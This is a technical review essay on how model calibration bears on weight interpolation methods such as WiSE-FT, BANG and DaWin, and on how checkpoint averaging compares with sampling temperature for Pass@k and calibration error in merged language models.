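Wortsman and colleagues object that averaging outputs can ease the trade-off between reference and shifted accuracy without calibration, as it did in their own work. The per-dataset results of Kumar and colleagues support this. On the natural shifts, the uncalibrated average of probabilities had a mean accuracy of 89.9% on reference data and 73.4% on shifted data, better than either member model. *Calibrated Ensembles*, an earlier workshop version of Kumar and colleagues' paper, calls the uncalibrated average "a strong baseline" that loses only a little shifted accuracy relative to the robust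 model.

Differences in the size of the scale mismatch explain most of the disagreement. Both groups studied zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet. Kumar and colleagues' two endpoints had ECEs of 2.4% and 2.2% on ImageNet before any scaling, so there was little to correct. The uncalibrated average of logits scored 66.3% over the three shifted sets, against 62.5% for the zero-shot model and 54.8% for the fine-tuned one. Calibrating both endpoints before averaging raised the score to only 66.5%.

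In Wortsman and colleagues' last-layer experiments, even a twofold mismatch in scale would have reduced performance by about a point at most. With end-to-end fine-tuning, the scales were probably close too, because training started from the zero-shot logits.

In most of the other pairs, the two models' scales are not linked in this way. On DomainNet, one model had a new last layer trained on a frozen CLIP encoder, and the other had every weight fine-tuned. Averaging their logits gave 75.7% accuracy on shifted data without calibration and 84.4% with it.

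Kumar and colleagues reply that finding a good mixing coefficient may require shifted data, and that choosing one by reference accuracy works badly. This is a fair criticism of tuning α, but it doesn't apply to fixing α at 0.5, as Wortsman and colleagues recommend. A fixed α is safe when the endpoints' logits have similar scales, and calibration on reference data is an easy precaution when they may not. However, these results all come from combining models' outputs, not averaging their weights.

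## Balanced averaging: reducing the fine-tuned model's overconfidence before interpolation

Kumar and colleagues could calibrate each model before combining them because they averaged outputs. Averaging weights merges the models before they produce any probabilities, so their outputs can't be calibrated separately. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model in a way that keeps it from becoming too confident, then average its weights with the zero-shot model's. This method, balanced averaging (BANG), raised accuracy on the shifted sets from WiSE-FT's 63.0% to 64.9%. They attribute much of the gain to better calibration, which makes their work the most direct test of whether the two models' confidence affects the accuracy of their weight average.

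### Why an overconfident endpoint could do harm

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with the same settings as WiSE-FT and plotted mean confidence against accuracy, but did not report ECE. As in the earlier measurements of OpenAI's models, the zero-shot model was well calibrated on shifted data and the fine-tuned one was overconfident. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model had an accuracy of 37% and a mean confidence above 70%. A temperature fitted on ImageNet corrected the model's confidence on ImageNet, but its mean confidence on ImageNet-A was still above 60%, more than 20 points higher than its accuracy.

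A toy problem with three classes shows how this could harm an average. Each model uses two stable features, which always point to the true class, and three spurious ones, such as the background. The spurious features also point to the true class in the training data, but under distribution shift each points to a random class with probability p. Every feature adds 1 to the logit of the class it points to. If class 1 is correct and all three spurious features point to class 2, the logits are (2, 3, 0) and the model wrongly predicts class 2.

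Two models that use different features rarely fail in this way together. In simulations with p = 0.9, each model had an accuracy of about 86.6%, and averaging them raised accuracy to 97.4%.

Multiplying both the fine-tuned model's features and its last layer by λ scales its logits by λ² but leaves its predictions unchanged. At λ = √5, the logits (2, 3, 0) become (10, 15, 0). Even if all five of the zero-shot model's features point to class 1, its logits are only (5, 0, 0), and the sum is a tie at (15, 15, 0). For any larger λ, the average repeats the fine-tuned model's error whatever the zero-shot model predicts. The average then loses more than 34p³/729 in accuracy (Proposition 4 in the paper), or 3.4 points at p = 0.9. Lin and colleagues chose this large, fivefold mismatch in logits for illustration.

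### Fine-tuning with softer targets

BANG uses two existing training methods, separately or together. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the true class from 1 to 1 − ε and spreads ε evenly over the other classes. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the predicted probabilities equal these targets. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, this happens when the true class's logit is log(0.9 / (0.1/999)) ≈ 9.1 higher than each of the others, whereas with ordinary labels the loss keeps falling as this gap grows.

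Mixup blends two training examples using a random number m between 0 and 1:

image = m·image_i + (1 − m)·image_j

label = m·label_i + (1 − m)·label_j

In Mixup, a blend of 70% lemon and 30% bucket has a target of 0.7 for lemon and 0.3 for bucket, so the loss penalises certainty about either. But Mixup also gives the model many new training images, which can make it more accurate.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first row contains the WiSE-FT paper's own figures at α = 0.5. The zero-shot model scored 68.3 on ImageNet and 58.1 on the shifted sets.

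| Fine-tuning | ImageNet, fine-tuned | ImageNet, average | Shifted, fine-tuned | Shifted, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard (WiSE-FT) | 81.3 | 81.7 | 53.8 | 63.0 |
| Label smoothing | 82.0 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| Mixup | 83.0 | 81.5 | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 82.9 | 81.6 | 56.6 | 64.9 |

(Lin and colleagues say they used ε = 0.10 here. The figures in the last row match their runs with 0.15 for the fine-tuned model and 0.05 for the average, but with Mixup the choice of ε hardly matters.)

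The mean gain of 1.9 points is uneven. About 60% of it comes from ImageNet-A, where the average rose from 52.2% to 58.2%. The gains on the other four sets were between 0.3 and 1.6 points.

### Better calibrated or simply more accurate

Mixup made the fine-tuned model itself 3.0 points more accurate on shifted data, so the averaged model might have improved even if confidence played no role. A straight line between the endpoints' accuracies gives a rough estimate of that improvement, which at α = 0.5 is half of the fine-tuned model's gain, or 1.5 points.

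| Fine-tuning | Gain of the fine-tuned model | Gain of the line at α = 0.5 | Gain of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label smoothing | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Mixup | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

By this measure, the better endpoint could account for nearly all of the gain with Mixup and about three quarters of the gain with both methods. The line is only a benchmark, because a more accurate endpoint could contribute more or less than half of its own gain.

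Label smoothing provides better evidence for a role of confidence. Lin and colleagues also tried ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.20, which gave the fine-tuned model shifted accuracies of 53.6% and 53.7%, slightly below the 53.8% of standard fine-tuning. The averages still reached 63.6% and 63.4%, which is 0.6 and 0.4 points higher than with the standard fine-tuned model. These gains are small and reported without error bars. They also don't keep growing with more smoothing, since the average peaked at ε = 0.10. Smoothing also changes what the network learns, as well as its confidence.

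The paper tries to rule out data augmentation as the explanation by fine-tuning with flipped, rotated or recoloured images. None of these reduced overconfidence, and the averaged models scored 63.1%, 63.1% and 63.4%. But they also didn't make the fine-tuned model much more accurate (53.3%, 53.3% and 54.2%). A useful control would have matched Mixup's accuracy without its effect on confidence, and these augmentations don't reach that accuracy.

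The ImageNet results fit the idea that BANG reduces the fine-tuned model's influence. Standard averaging raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.3% to 81.7%, while averaging the Mixup model lowered it from 83.0% to 81.5%, as if the average lay closer to the zero-shot model. But a smaller α on the ordinary WiSE-FT path can't reproduce BANG's result, because the best single α there reaches only about 63.5% accuracy under distribution shift.

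### The rescaling test

Rescaling the fine-tuned model could separate the two explanations without retraining. If one divides its weights to lower its confidence without changing any prediction, its accuracy stays the same, so any change in the averaged model must come from scale.

According to the paper's main text, dividing the fine-tuned weights by several scalars nearly matches BANG's performance. In one appendix experiment, Lin and colleagues kept the averaged encoder at α = 0.5 and changed only the share of the fine-tuned last layer. In the other, they changed the share of the fine-tuned weights throughout the network. In both, they tried shares of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and kept the best one for each shifted set.

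| Model | Share of fine-tuned encoder | Share of fine-tuned last layer | Shifted accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WiSE-FT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 63.0 |
| Last layer only | 0.5 | best of 0.2 to 0.5 | 63.0 |
| Whole network | best of 0.2 to 0.5 | same as encoder | 64.1 |
| BANG | | | 64.9 |

The last-layer experiment is a valid version of the test. Dividing the last layer by c is the same as applying a temperature of c, so the fine-tuned model's own predictions don't change. The division has the same effect on the average's predictions as giving the fine-tuned layer a share of 1/(1 + c), so the four shares correspond to dividing by 4, 2.33, 1.5 and 1. Accuracy didn't improve, even though Lin and colleagues used the test labels to choose the best value for each set.

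They explain this result by arguing that the encoder's weights are imbalanced too, so correcting the last layer is not enough. That is the reason for the whole-network experiment, which recovers 1.1 of BANG's 1.9 points. But its printed formula is

θ = (1 − α)·θ0 + α·θ1,

which is ordinary WiSE-FT with a different α. It doesn't divide the fine-tuned weights by anything, and the fine-tuned endpoint remains as overconfident as before.

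In the toy problem, this is equivalent to dividing the fine-tuned weights by c, because

(θ0 + θ1/c)/2 = k·[(1 − β)·θ0 + β·θ1], where β = 1/(1 + c) and k = (1 + 1/c)/2,

and multiplying all the weights by k changes no prediction. A vision transformer such as ViT-B/16 doesn't have this property. Its attention weights come from a softmax over products of two weight matrices, so dividing every weight by the same number spreads the attention more evenly over the image. It also changes how much each block adds to the signal that bypasses it. Literally dividing the whole fine-tuned network by c could therefore change its predictions, and the test would no longer hold its accuracy fixed. CLIP also normalises the image vector to length 1, so a longer vector from the encoder wouldn't raise the logits anyway.

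The 64.1% measures the benefit of choosing α separately for each shifted set using that set's labels. Since α = 0.5 was one of the options, the result could not have been worse than WiSE-FT's, barring differences between runs. The experiment suggests that the fine-tuned model has too much influence at α = 0.5 on some sets, but it doesn't establish that overconfidence is the reason, since the model could be less accurate on those sets.

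A count of corrected errors is ambiguous in the same way. Averaged over the five shifted sets, WiSE-FT was right on 10.6% of all images where the zero-shot model was right and the fine-tuned model wrong, compared with 13.4% for BANG. Lin and colleagues also measured each endpoint's margin on these images, meaning the probability of the true class minus that of the most probable wrong class. On average, the sum of the two margins was negative for WiSE-FT and positive for BANG, so BANG's fine-tuned model no longer dominated where it was wrong.

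This is what better-balanced confidence should do, but lowering α would also correct more of the fine-tuned model's errors. BANG's overall accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, so it must have lost about 0.9 points on all other images combined. Simply giving the zero-shot model more weight would lose accuracy on images that only the fine-tuned model gets right, but the paper doesn't report how much of BANG's loss came from those images.

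### When both endpoints are wrong

Some of WiSE-FT's accuracy comes from images that both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models misclassify. Lin and colleagues sorted the images by whether each of these models and their average were right. On about 0.5% of each dataset, only the average was wrong. Images that only the average classified correctly were much more common, particularly in shifted data.

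The paper plots the size of this group without tabulating it, but the text allows a rough lower bound. Lin and colleagues subtract the 0.5% to allow for chance changes caused by averaging weights. On ImageNet-R, what remains is larger than the average's entire lead over the better endpoint. That lead is 1.1 points in the WiSE-FT results, so the average corrected at least about 1.6% of all ImageNet-R images on which both endpoints failed. The same reasoning gives at least 2.9% for ImageNet-A. (One passage of the appendix names ImageNet Sketch instead of ImageNet-A as the second such set.)

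On ImageNet-R, therefore, the average did worse than the zero-shot model on images that exactly one endpoint got right. Its entire lead over the zero-shot model came from images that both endpoints got right or both got wrong. This is evidence against the idea that averaging works mainly because the more reliable model tends to be more confident and so determines the averaged prediction.

Choosing the more confident endpoint for each image cannot produce these corrections, however well the models are calibrated first, because it always returns one endpoint's prediction and here both are wrong. Averaging can return a third class. In the paper's example, the classes are dog, cow and camel, and the image shows a brown dog standing on grass. One model associates grass with cows and the other associates brown fur with camels, so the first can predict cow and the second camel while their average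 predicts dog.

| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model's logits | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second model's logits | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models rank the correct class second but make different mistakes, so the average is right.

A large mismatch in confidence can still prevent such a correction. If we multiply the second model's logits by c, the average predicts "dog" only when c is between 0.5 and 2. It predicts "camel" when c is above 2 and "cow" when c is below 0.5. But matching the models' confidence wouldn't help if they had made the same mistake, so calibration can't be the whole cause of WiSE-FT's accuracy gain.

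Lin and colleagues used handwritten digits to isolate how much different mistakes contribute to the gain from averaging. They surrounded each digit with 32 coloured patches whose colours matched the label perfectly in training but were random with probability p at test time. They trained two small networks that differed only in their random starting weights, so there is no obvious reason for one to be much more confident than the other. At p = 0.8, the networks had accuracies of 48.6% and 49.3%, and averaging their outputs gave 55.3%. When all 32 patches had the same colour, so that both networks could learn only one misleading feature, the networks scored 27.9% and 28.1%, and their average scored 27.9%.

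### Choosing α for each image

If confidence indicates which endpoint to trust on a particular image, α should differ from image to image. Oh, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DaWin*, set it from the entropy of each endpoint's predictions. (Oh is also the first author of the CaRot paper.) The entropy H = −Σ_k p_k·log p_k is low when a model puts most of its probability on one class. With H0 for the zero-shot model and H1 for the fine-tuned one, the mixing coefficient is

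α(x) = exp(−H1) / (exp(−H0) + exp(−H1)).

If H0 is 0.5 and H1 is 1.5, α is 0.27, so the merged network is mostly the zero-shot model. Merging the weights separately for every image would be slow, so DaWin sorts the images into two to five groups with similar coefficients and merges once per group. A further adjustment uses the mean entropy over the whole test set, so it requires all the test images at once, but it adds only 0.1 to 0.3 points of accuracy on shifted data.

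The table compares percentage accuracy on shifted data for three sizes of CLIP. Because Oh, Li and colleagues chose WiSE-FT's α on ImageNet validation images, which tends to favour the fine-tuned model, WiSE-FT is a slightly weak baseline on shifted data.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 48.5 | 57.7 | 70.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 47.1 | 56.3 | 70.6 |
| WiSE-FT, one α for all images | 51.0 | 64.2 | 73.2 |
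| Endpoint with the lower entropy | 52.9 | 64.9 | 74.7 |
| Averaged outputs, α from entropy | 52.7 | 64.9 | 75.1 |
| DaWin (averaged weights, α from entropy) | 54.4 | 66.9 | 76.0 |

Using the endpoint with the lower entropy on each image beat WiSE-FT for every model size, so an endpoint's confidence on an image indicates whether to trust it. DaWin added another 1.3 to 2.0 points. Some of that gain may come from images on which both endpoints are wrong, since choosing between the endpoints cannot correct those. On ImageNet itself, DaWin was 0.1 to 0.4 points less accurate than WiSE-FT.

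Entropy is still a limited guide to choosing α. When Oh, Li and colleagues used the true labels to set α for each ViT-B/32 image, according to the probability each endpoint gave to the correct class, shifted accuracy rose to 60.6%. DaWin achieves about a third of that gain over WiSE-FT. Using the labels to choose a single α for each test set gave 55.0%, slightly better than DaWin. Choosing α to suit a dataset can therefore raise accuracy by several points without changing either model's confidence, which supports the interpretation that the gain to 64.1% in the rescaling test came from tuning α.

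The paper also includes a lemma stating that endpoints that classify an image correctly receive at least an equal share of the weight, provided their entropy is no higher than that of the endpoints that misclassify it. This condition can fail when an endpoint is overconfident.

For this reason, DaWin applies temperature scaling, fitted on ImageNet validation images, before computing the entropies. The main comparisons all include this step, so they don't show how much it contributes. A small example suggests that moderate errors of scale do limited harm. Suppose the zero-shot logits are (2, 1, 0) and the fine-tuned logits are (0, 2, 1). Both entropies are 0.83, so α is 0.5. Doubling the fine-tuned logits lowers that model's entropy to 0.44 but raises α to only 0.60. A rule that picks the model with the lower entropy is more sensitive to such errors, because the same doubling turns a tie into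 a choice of the fine-tuned model. Lin and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on ImageNet leaves the fine-tuned model overconfident on shifted data, but DaWin still improved accuracy there.

Higher accuracy came with more confident predictions. On ImageNet-A, the ordinary weight average of the ViT-B/32 endpoints had lower mean entropy than either endpoint, and DaWin's was lower still. This was true even of images that both endpoints misclassified, where most of the added confidence was probably misplaced. Oh et al. don't report ECE in these comparisons, so DaWin may have become worse calibrated as its accuracy rose.

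*Robust Fine-Tuning and Adaptation of Zero-Shot Models via Adaptive Weight-Space Ensembling* (Döbler, Feil and colleagues, 2024) uses entropy more directly. Its method, AdaWiSE, uses Bayesian optimisation at test time to find the α that minimises the entropy of the interpolated model's predictions. Calibrating the endpoints first could matter more here, because if the fine-tuned logits are large enough, entropy is lowest near α = 1 whether or not the fine-tuned model is accurate, so the search could select the overconfident endpoint.

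Liang and colleagues found that test-time prompt tuning raised both accuracy and ECE. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports a more extreme case on the same four ImageNet variants, again without weight averaging. The TPS method raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 57.2% to 63.2%, about as large a gain over the zero-shot model as WiSE-FT's, but it also raised ECE from 5.0% to 28.5%. Temperature scaling reduced ECE to 14.1%, and a correction that raises entropy towards the zero-shot model's level reduced it to 8.2%.

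## Interpolation against sampling temperature in language models

Test-time prompt tuning makes CLIP more accurate by making its predictions more confident. When a language model solves maths problems, users often sample several answers to the same problem, and a model that is too confident wastes samples by repeating answers. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reduced this repetition with WiSE-FT and compared the method with raising the temperature.

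### One sampled answer or several

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every possible token, divides the logits by the sampling temperature T, converts the results to probabilities, and draws the next token at random from them. Because the draws are random, sampling again can produce a different answer.

Let ρ be the probability that one sampled solution to a given problem ends in the right answer. This is Pass@1. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent samples is right:

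Pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

Pass@k is the highest accuracy possible when choosing one of the k answers. In practice, people choose by majority vote or with a separate model that scores solutions.

Pass@1 and Pass@4 can rank models differently. Suppose an early checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) solves every problem with probability 0.4 on each attempt, while a late checkpoint always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The late checkpoint has the higher Pass@1, 0.60 against 0.40, but its Pass@4 is also 0.60, below the early checkpoint's 0.87.

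Dang and colleagues found this pattern in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They fine-tuned the models for 10 epochs on 30,000 rephrased problems from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and sampled 100 solutions per test problem. Pass@1 kept rising during training, while Pass@4 and Pass@32 peaked early. Gemma's solutions to the same GSM8K problem became more alike in their final answers, arithmetic steps and wording.

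The same effect appears in a linear classifier with two classes and 1,000 features. Once the classifier had separated its training examples, its weights kept growing, which pushed ρ, the probability of a correct answer, towards 0 or 1 on the test examples. Pass@k fell while Pass@1 improved. If the weights had grown without changing direction, a higher sampling temperature would have undone the change exactly. Interpolation therefore has an advantage over temperature only if fine-tuning changes more than the scale of the logits.

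### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

Dang and colleagues averaged each later checkpoint with the one from the end of the first epoch, using equal weights. The averaged models' Pass@1 and Pass@k both rose throughout training. Other mixing coefficients also gave models with a higher Pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher Pass@k than the early one. Most of these results appear only in plots. The one figure given in the text is for Gemma on 500 MATH problems, where choosing among several samples worked 5–7% better with the averaged model than with the last checkpoint.

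They also fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 114,000 general reasoning examples and tested it on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Averaging the checkpoints from epochs 3 and 5 again improved both measures. This is weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems, and Pass@k still rose during fine-tuning here, though more slowly.

The comparison with temperature used Gemma's solutions to GSM8K problems, sampled at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6. Higher temperatures raised Pass@k, but no checkpoint from ordinary fine-tuning reached the Pass@k of the final averaged model.

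Ordinary sampling from the last checkpoint of Qwen-2.5-0.5B had a Pass@8 of 0.737 at the best of five temperatures. Min-p, which excludes tokens that are much less likely than the top one, raised this to 0.744. Guessing the eight most probable distinct answers would have given 0.878. The right answer was often among the model's most probable answers, but sampling missed it by repeating the same few. Dang and colleagues don't include averaged models in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the gap interpolation closes.

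### The bias and variance of Pass@k

Dang and colleagues explain their results with an upper bound on mean Pass@k over a set of problems:

mean Pass@k ≤ 1 − (b² + v)^(k/2)

Here b, which they call bias, is the mean of 1 − ρ, or the average error rate of a sampled answer. The variance of ρ across problems, v, measures how unevenly the model's success is spread over them. Both meanings are unusual, and variance would usually refer to how much models differ between training runs.

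The mean of (1 − ρ)² equals b² + v, because a mean square is the squared mean plus the variance. The bound is therefore exact for k = 2. For k above 2, (1 − ρ)^k is a convex function of (1 − ρ)², so by Jensen's inequality its mean is at least (b² + v)^(k/2). For k = 1 the inequality reverses, and the bound is false whenever v is positive.

In the example of the two checkpoints, the early one has b = 0.6 and v = 0, which gives a Pass@2 of 0.64. The late one has b = 0.4 and v = 0.24, which gives only 0.60 because its higher variance outweighs its lower error rate.

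For k > 2, lowering both b and v raises the upper bound on Pass@k but not necessarily Pass@k itself. Suppose model A always solves 20% of the problems and solves the others with probability 0.4, while model B never solves 10% and solves the others with probability 0.6. B has the lower mean error (0.46 against 0.48) and the lower variance (0.032 against 0.058). Yet B also has the lower Pass@4 (0.88 against 0.90), because extra samples can't help on the problems it never solves.

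The evidence that interpolation lowers both quantities comes from histograms of 1 − ρ for Gemma on GSM8K. The averaged model had lower mean error and variance than the last checkpoint. Sampling from the last checkpoint at T = 1.5 lowered the variance but raised the mean error. The paper's abstract states that temperature "inherently" trades one for the other, but the main text presents this only as a suspicion.

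To see when the trade-off occurs, suppose each problem has two possible answers. The model's top answer has a probability of 0.8 on every problem and is right on 80% of them.

| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy of the preferred answer | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pass@1 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Variance of ρ | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| Pass@4 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.13 |

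Raising the temperature lowers the variance and raises the error, as Dang and colleagues describe. This trade-off should be expected when a model's preferred answers are mostly right, but it isn't inherent in temperature. If the preferred answer were right on only 40% of the problems, raising the temperature would increase Pass@1 from 0.44 to 0.47 and still lower the variance.

### What applies to classifiers

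The comparison suggests that averaging weights, as WiSE-FT does, can do more than rescale logits. Interpolation can change which answer is most likely, unlike a single temperature, because it changes the gaps between logits by different amounts. If fine-tuning had only enlarged Gemma's logits, some temperature should have matched the averaged model, but none of the four tested did.

However, Pass@k does not measure calibration. In the table above, the higher temperature improves Pass@4 and turns a perfectly calibrated model into an underconfident one. Dang and colleagues don't report ECE, so their results don't establish that interpolation improves calibration more than adjusting the temperature does.

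The endpoints also differ from WiSE-FT's. The early checkpoint has already trained on the task for at least one epoch, and both endpoints come from the same run. In this respect the method is closer to stochastic weight averaging than to interpolating between zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP.

Sampling temperature also affects accuracy in ways that temperature scaling of a classifier can't. In the table, a sampled answer is right less often at T = 2, although the preferred answer is the same. With several tokens, even the preferred answer can change. Suppose a solution starts with X (probability 0.6) or Y (0.4). Y always leads to the same answer, while X leads to three different answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. At T = 1, the answer from Y is the most likely, at 0.40 against 0.24 for the likeliest answer from X. At T = 0.5, the answer from Y falls to 0.31 and the likeliest answer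 from X rises to 0.33, because the temperature acts on each step separately.

### Calibration error of merged language models

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured ECE directly for interpolations between base language models, trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned versions their developers released. The table shows their results on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, in percent.

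| Model | Base | Midpoint | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 / 2.4 | 30.4 / 27.4 | 29.8 / 64.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 / 2.4 | 44.0 / 26.6 | 39.8 / 53.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 / 3.7 | 51.6 / 22.2 | 47.8 / 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 / 5.5 | 29.0 / 11.3 | 28.1 / 33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 / 4.4 | 36.4 / 12.2 | 32.8 / 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 / 6.3 | 45.5 / 14.7 | 43.1 / 45.1 |
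| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 / 5.9 | 36.5 / 4.9 | 37.7 / 19.1 |

(The Llama midpoint lies on an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. For the other models, this made almost no difference.)

The pattern resembles WiSE-FT's on shifted images. For six of the seven models, the midpoint was more accurate than both endpoints and its ECE fell between theirs. For the seventh, Llama, the midpoint had a lower ECE than both endpoints, one point below the base model's.

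Higher accuracy explains little of the improvement in calibration over the instruction-tuned models. For the Gemma and Qwen models, ECE fell by 22 to 37 points, while accuracy rose by at most 4.2 points. The rest of the improvement must come from a reduction in confidence, which instruction tuning had inflated. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, instruction tuning raised mean confidence from around 40% to over 90%.

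Temperature scaling could probably supply much of that reduction, but Hu and colleagues report no temperature-scaled ECE. They object that a temperature can't improve accuracy and requires labelled data for each task. Both points are fair, but neither shows that merging calibrates better than a fitted temperature would. Merging also made Gemma-3-12B worse at following explicit instructions, which MMLU-Pro doesn't measure. On IFEval, which tests this ability, the midpoint scored 46%, against 77% for the instruction-tuned model.

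Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) applied temperature scaling in *EpiCaR*. They fine-tuned models on MATH with STaR, which trains a model on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and merged the fine-tuned models with the base models. Confidence here is the probability that the model gives to "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether its answer is correct. They fitted temperatures on 500 held-out problems. The table gives ECE in percent.

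| Model | STaR → merged | STaR → merged, after temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-1B | 83.8 → 83.8 | 51.5 → 51.5 |
| Llama-3-3B | 38.2 → 37.7 | 34.4 → 31.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.4 → 49.2 | 38.1 → 38.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 12.4 → 11.1 | 10.2 → 7.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.3 → 24.0 | 15.4 → 16.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 17.9 → 19.0 | 11.7 → 12.2 |

Merging changed little, although Yeom and colleagues chose the mixing coefficient that gave the best results. The largest gain, for Qwen-3-4B, became a small loss after temperature scaling, while two other models kept a gain of about 3 points. The Llama results are a poor test because those models solved only 3% to 14% of the problems. Temperature scaling can't move a "yes" probability from above 0.5 to below 0.5, so it can't correct a model that is nearly always wrong and nearly always outputs "yes".

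Their own training method, EpiCaR, also teaches the model to judge its solutions. It reduced Llama-3-3B's ECE from 37.6% for the base model to 10.8%. Merging then raised ECE to 16.7%. After temperature scaling, the merged and unmerged models had almost equal ECEs of 5.0% and 5.3%, so merging had mostly changed the scale of the model's confidence.

*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) reports a similar reversal in Laya, a 421-million-parameter language model that picks one of several options without generating text. The paper interpolates between Laya's released weights and weights fine-tuned on synthetic questions, and tests the models on 743 held-out questions of the same kinds.

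| Share of fine-tuned weights | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 72.9 | 29.6 |
| 0.1 | 79.1 | 31.2 |
| 0.3 | 85.1 | 26.6 |
| 0.5 | 89.6 | 16.8 |
| 0.7 | 91.9 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 91.5 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 92.6 | 4.0 |

The fine-tuned model is the better calibrated endpoint here, and the midpoint has four times the fine-tuned model's ECE. The midpoint's accuracy is 6.9 points above the average of the two endpoints' accuracies, almost the same gain as for WiSE-FT on shifted images. A large accuracy gain from averaging weights can therefore come with much worse calibration than the fine-tuned model's.

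The midpoint's ECE is 6.4 points higher than its error rate, so at least that much of the ECE must come from underconfident bins. Khan and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's stored temperature at every point on the path to reproduce what a user would get by merging without recalibrating. A lower temperature for the midpoint would raise its confidence and probably remove much of the calibration error.
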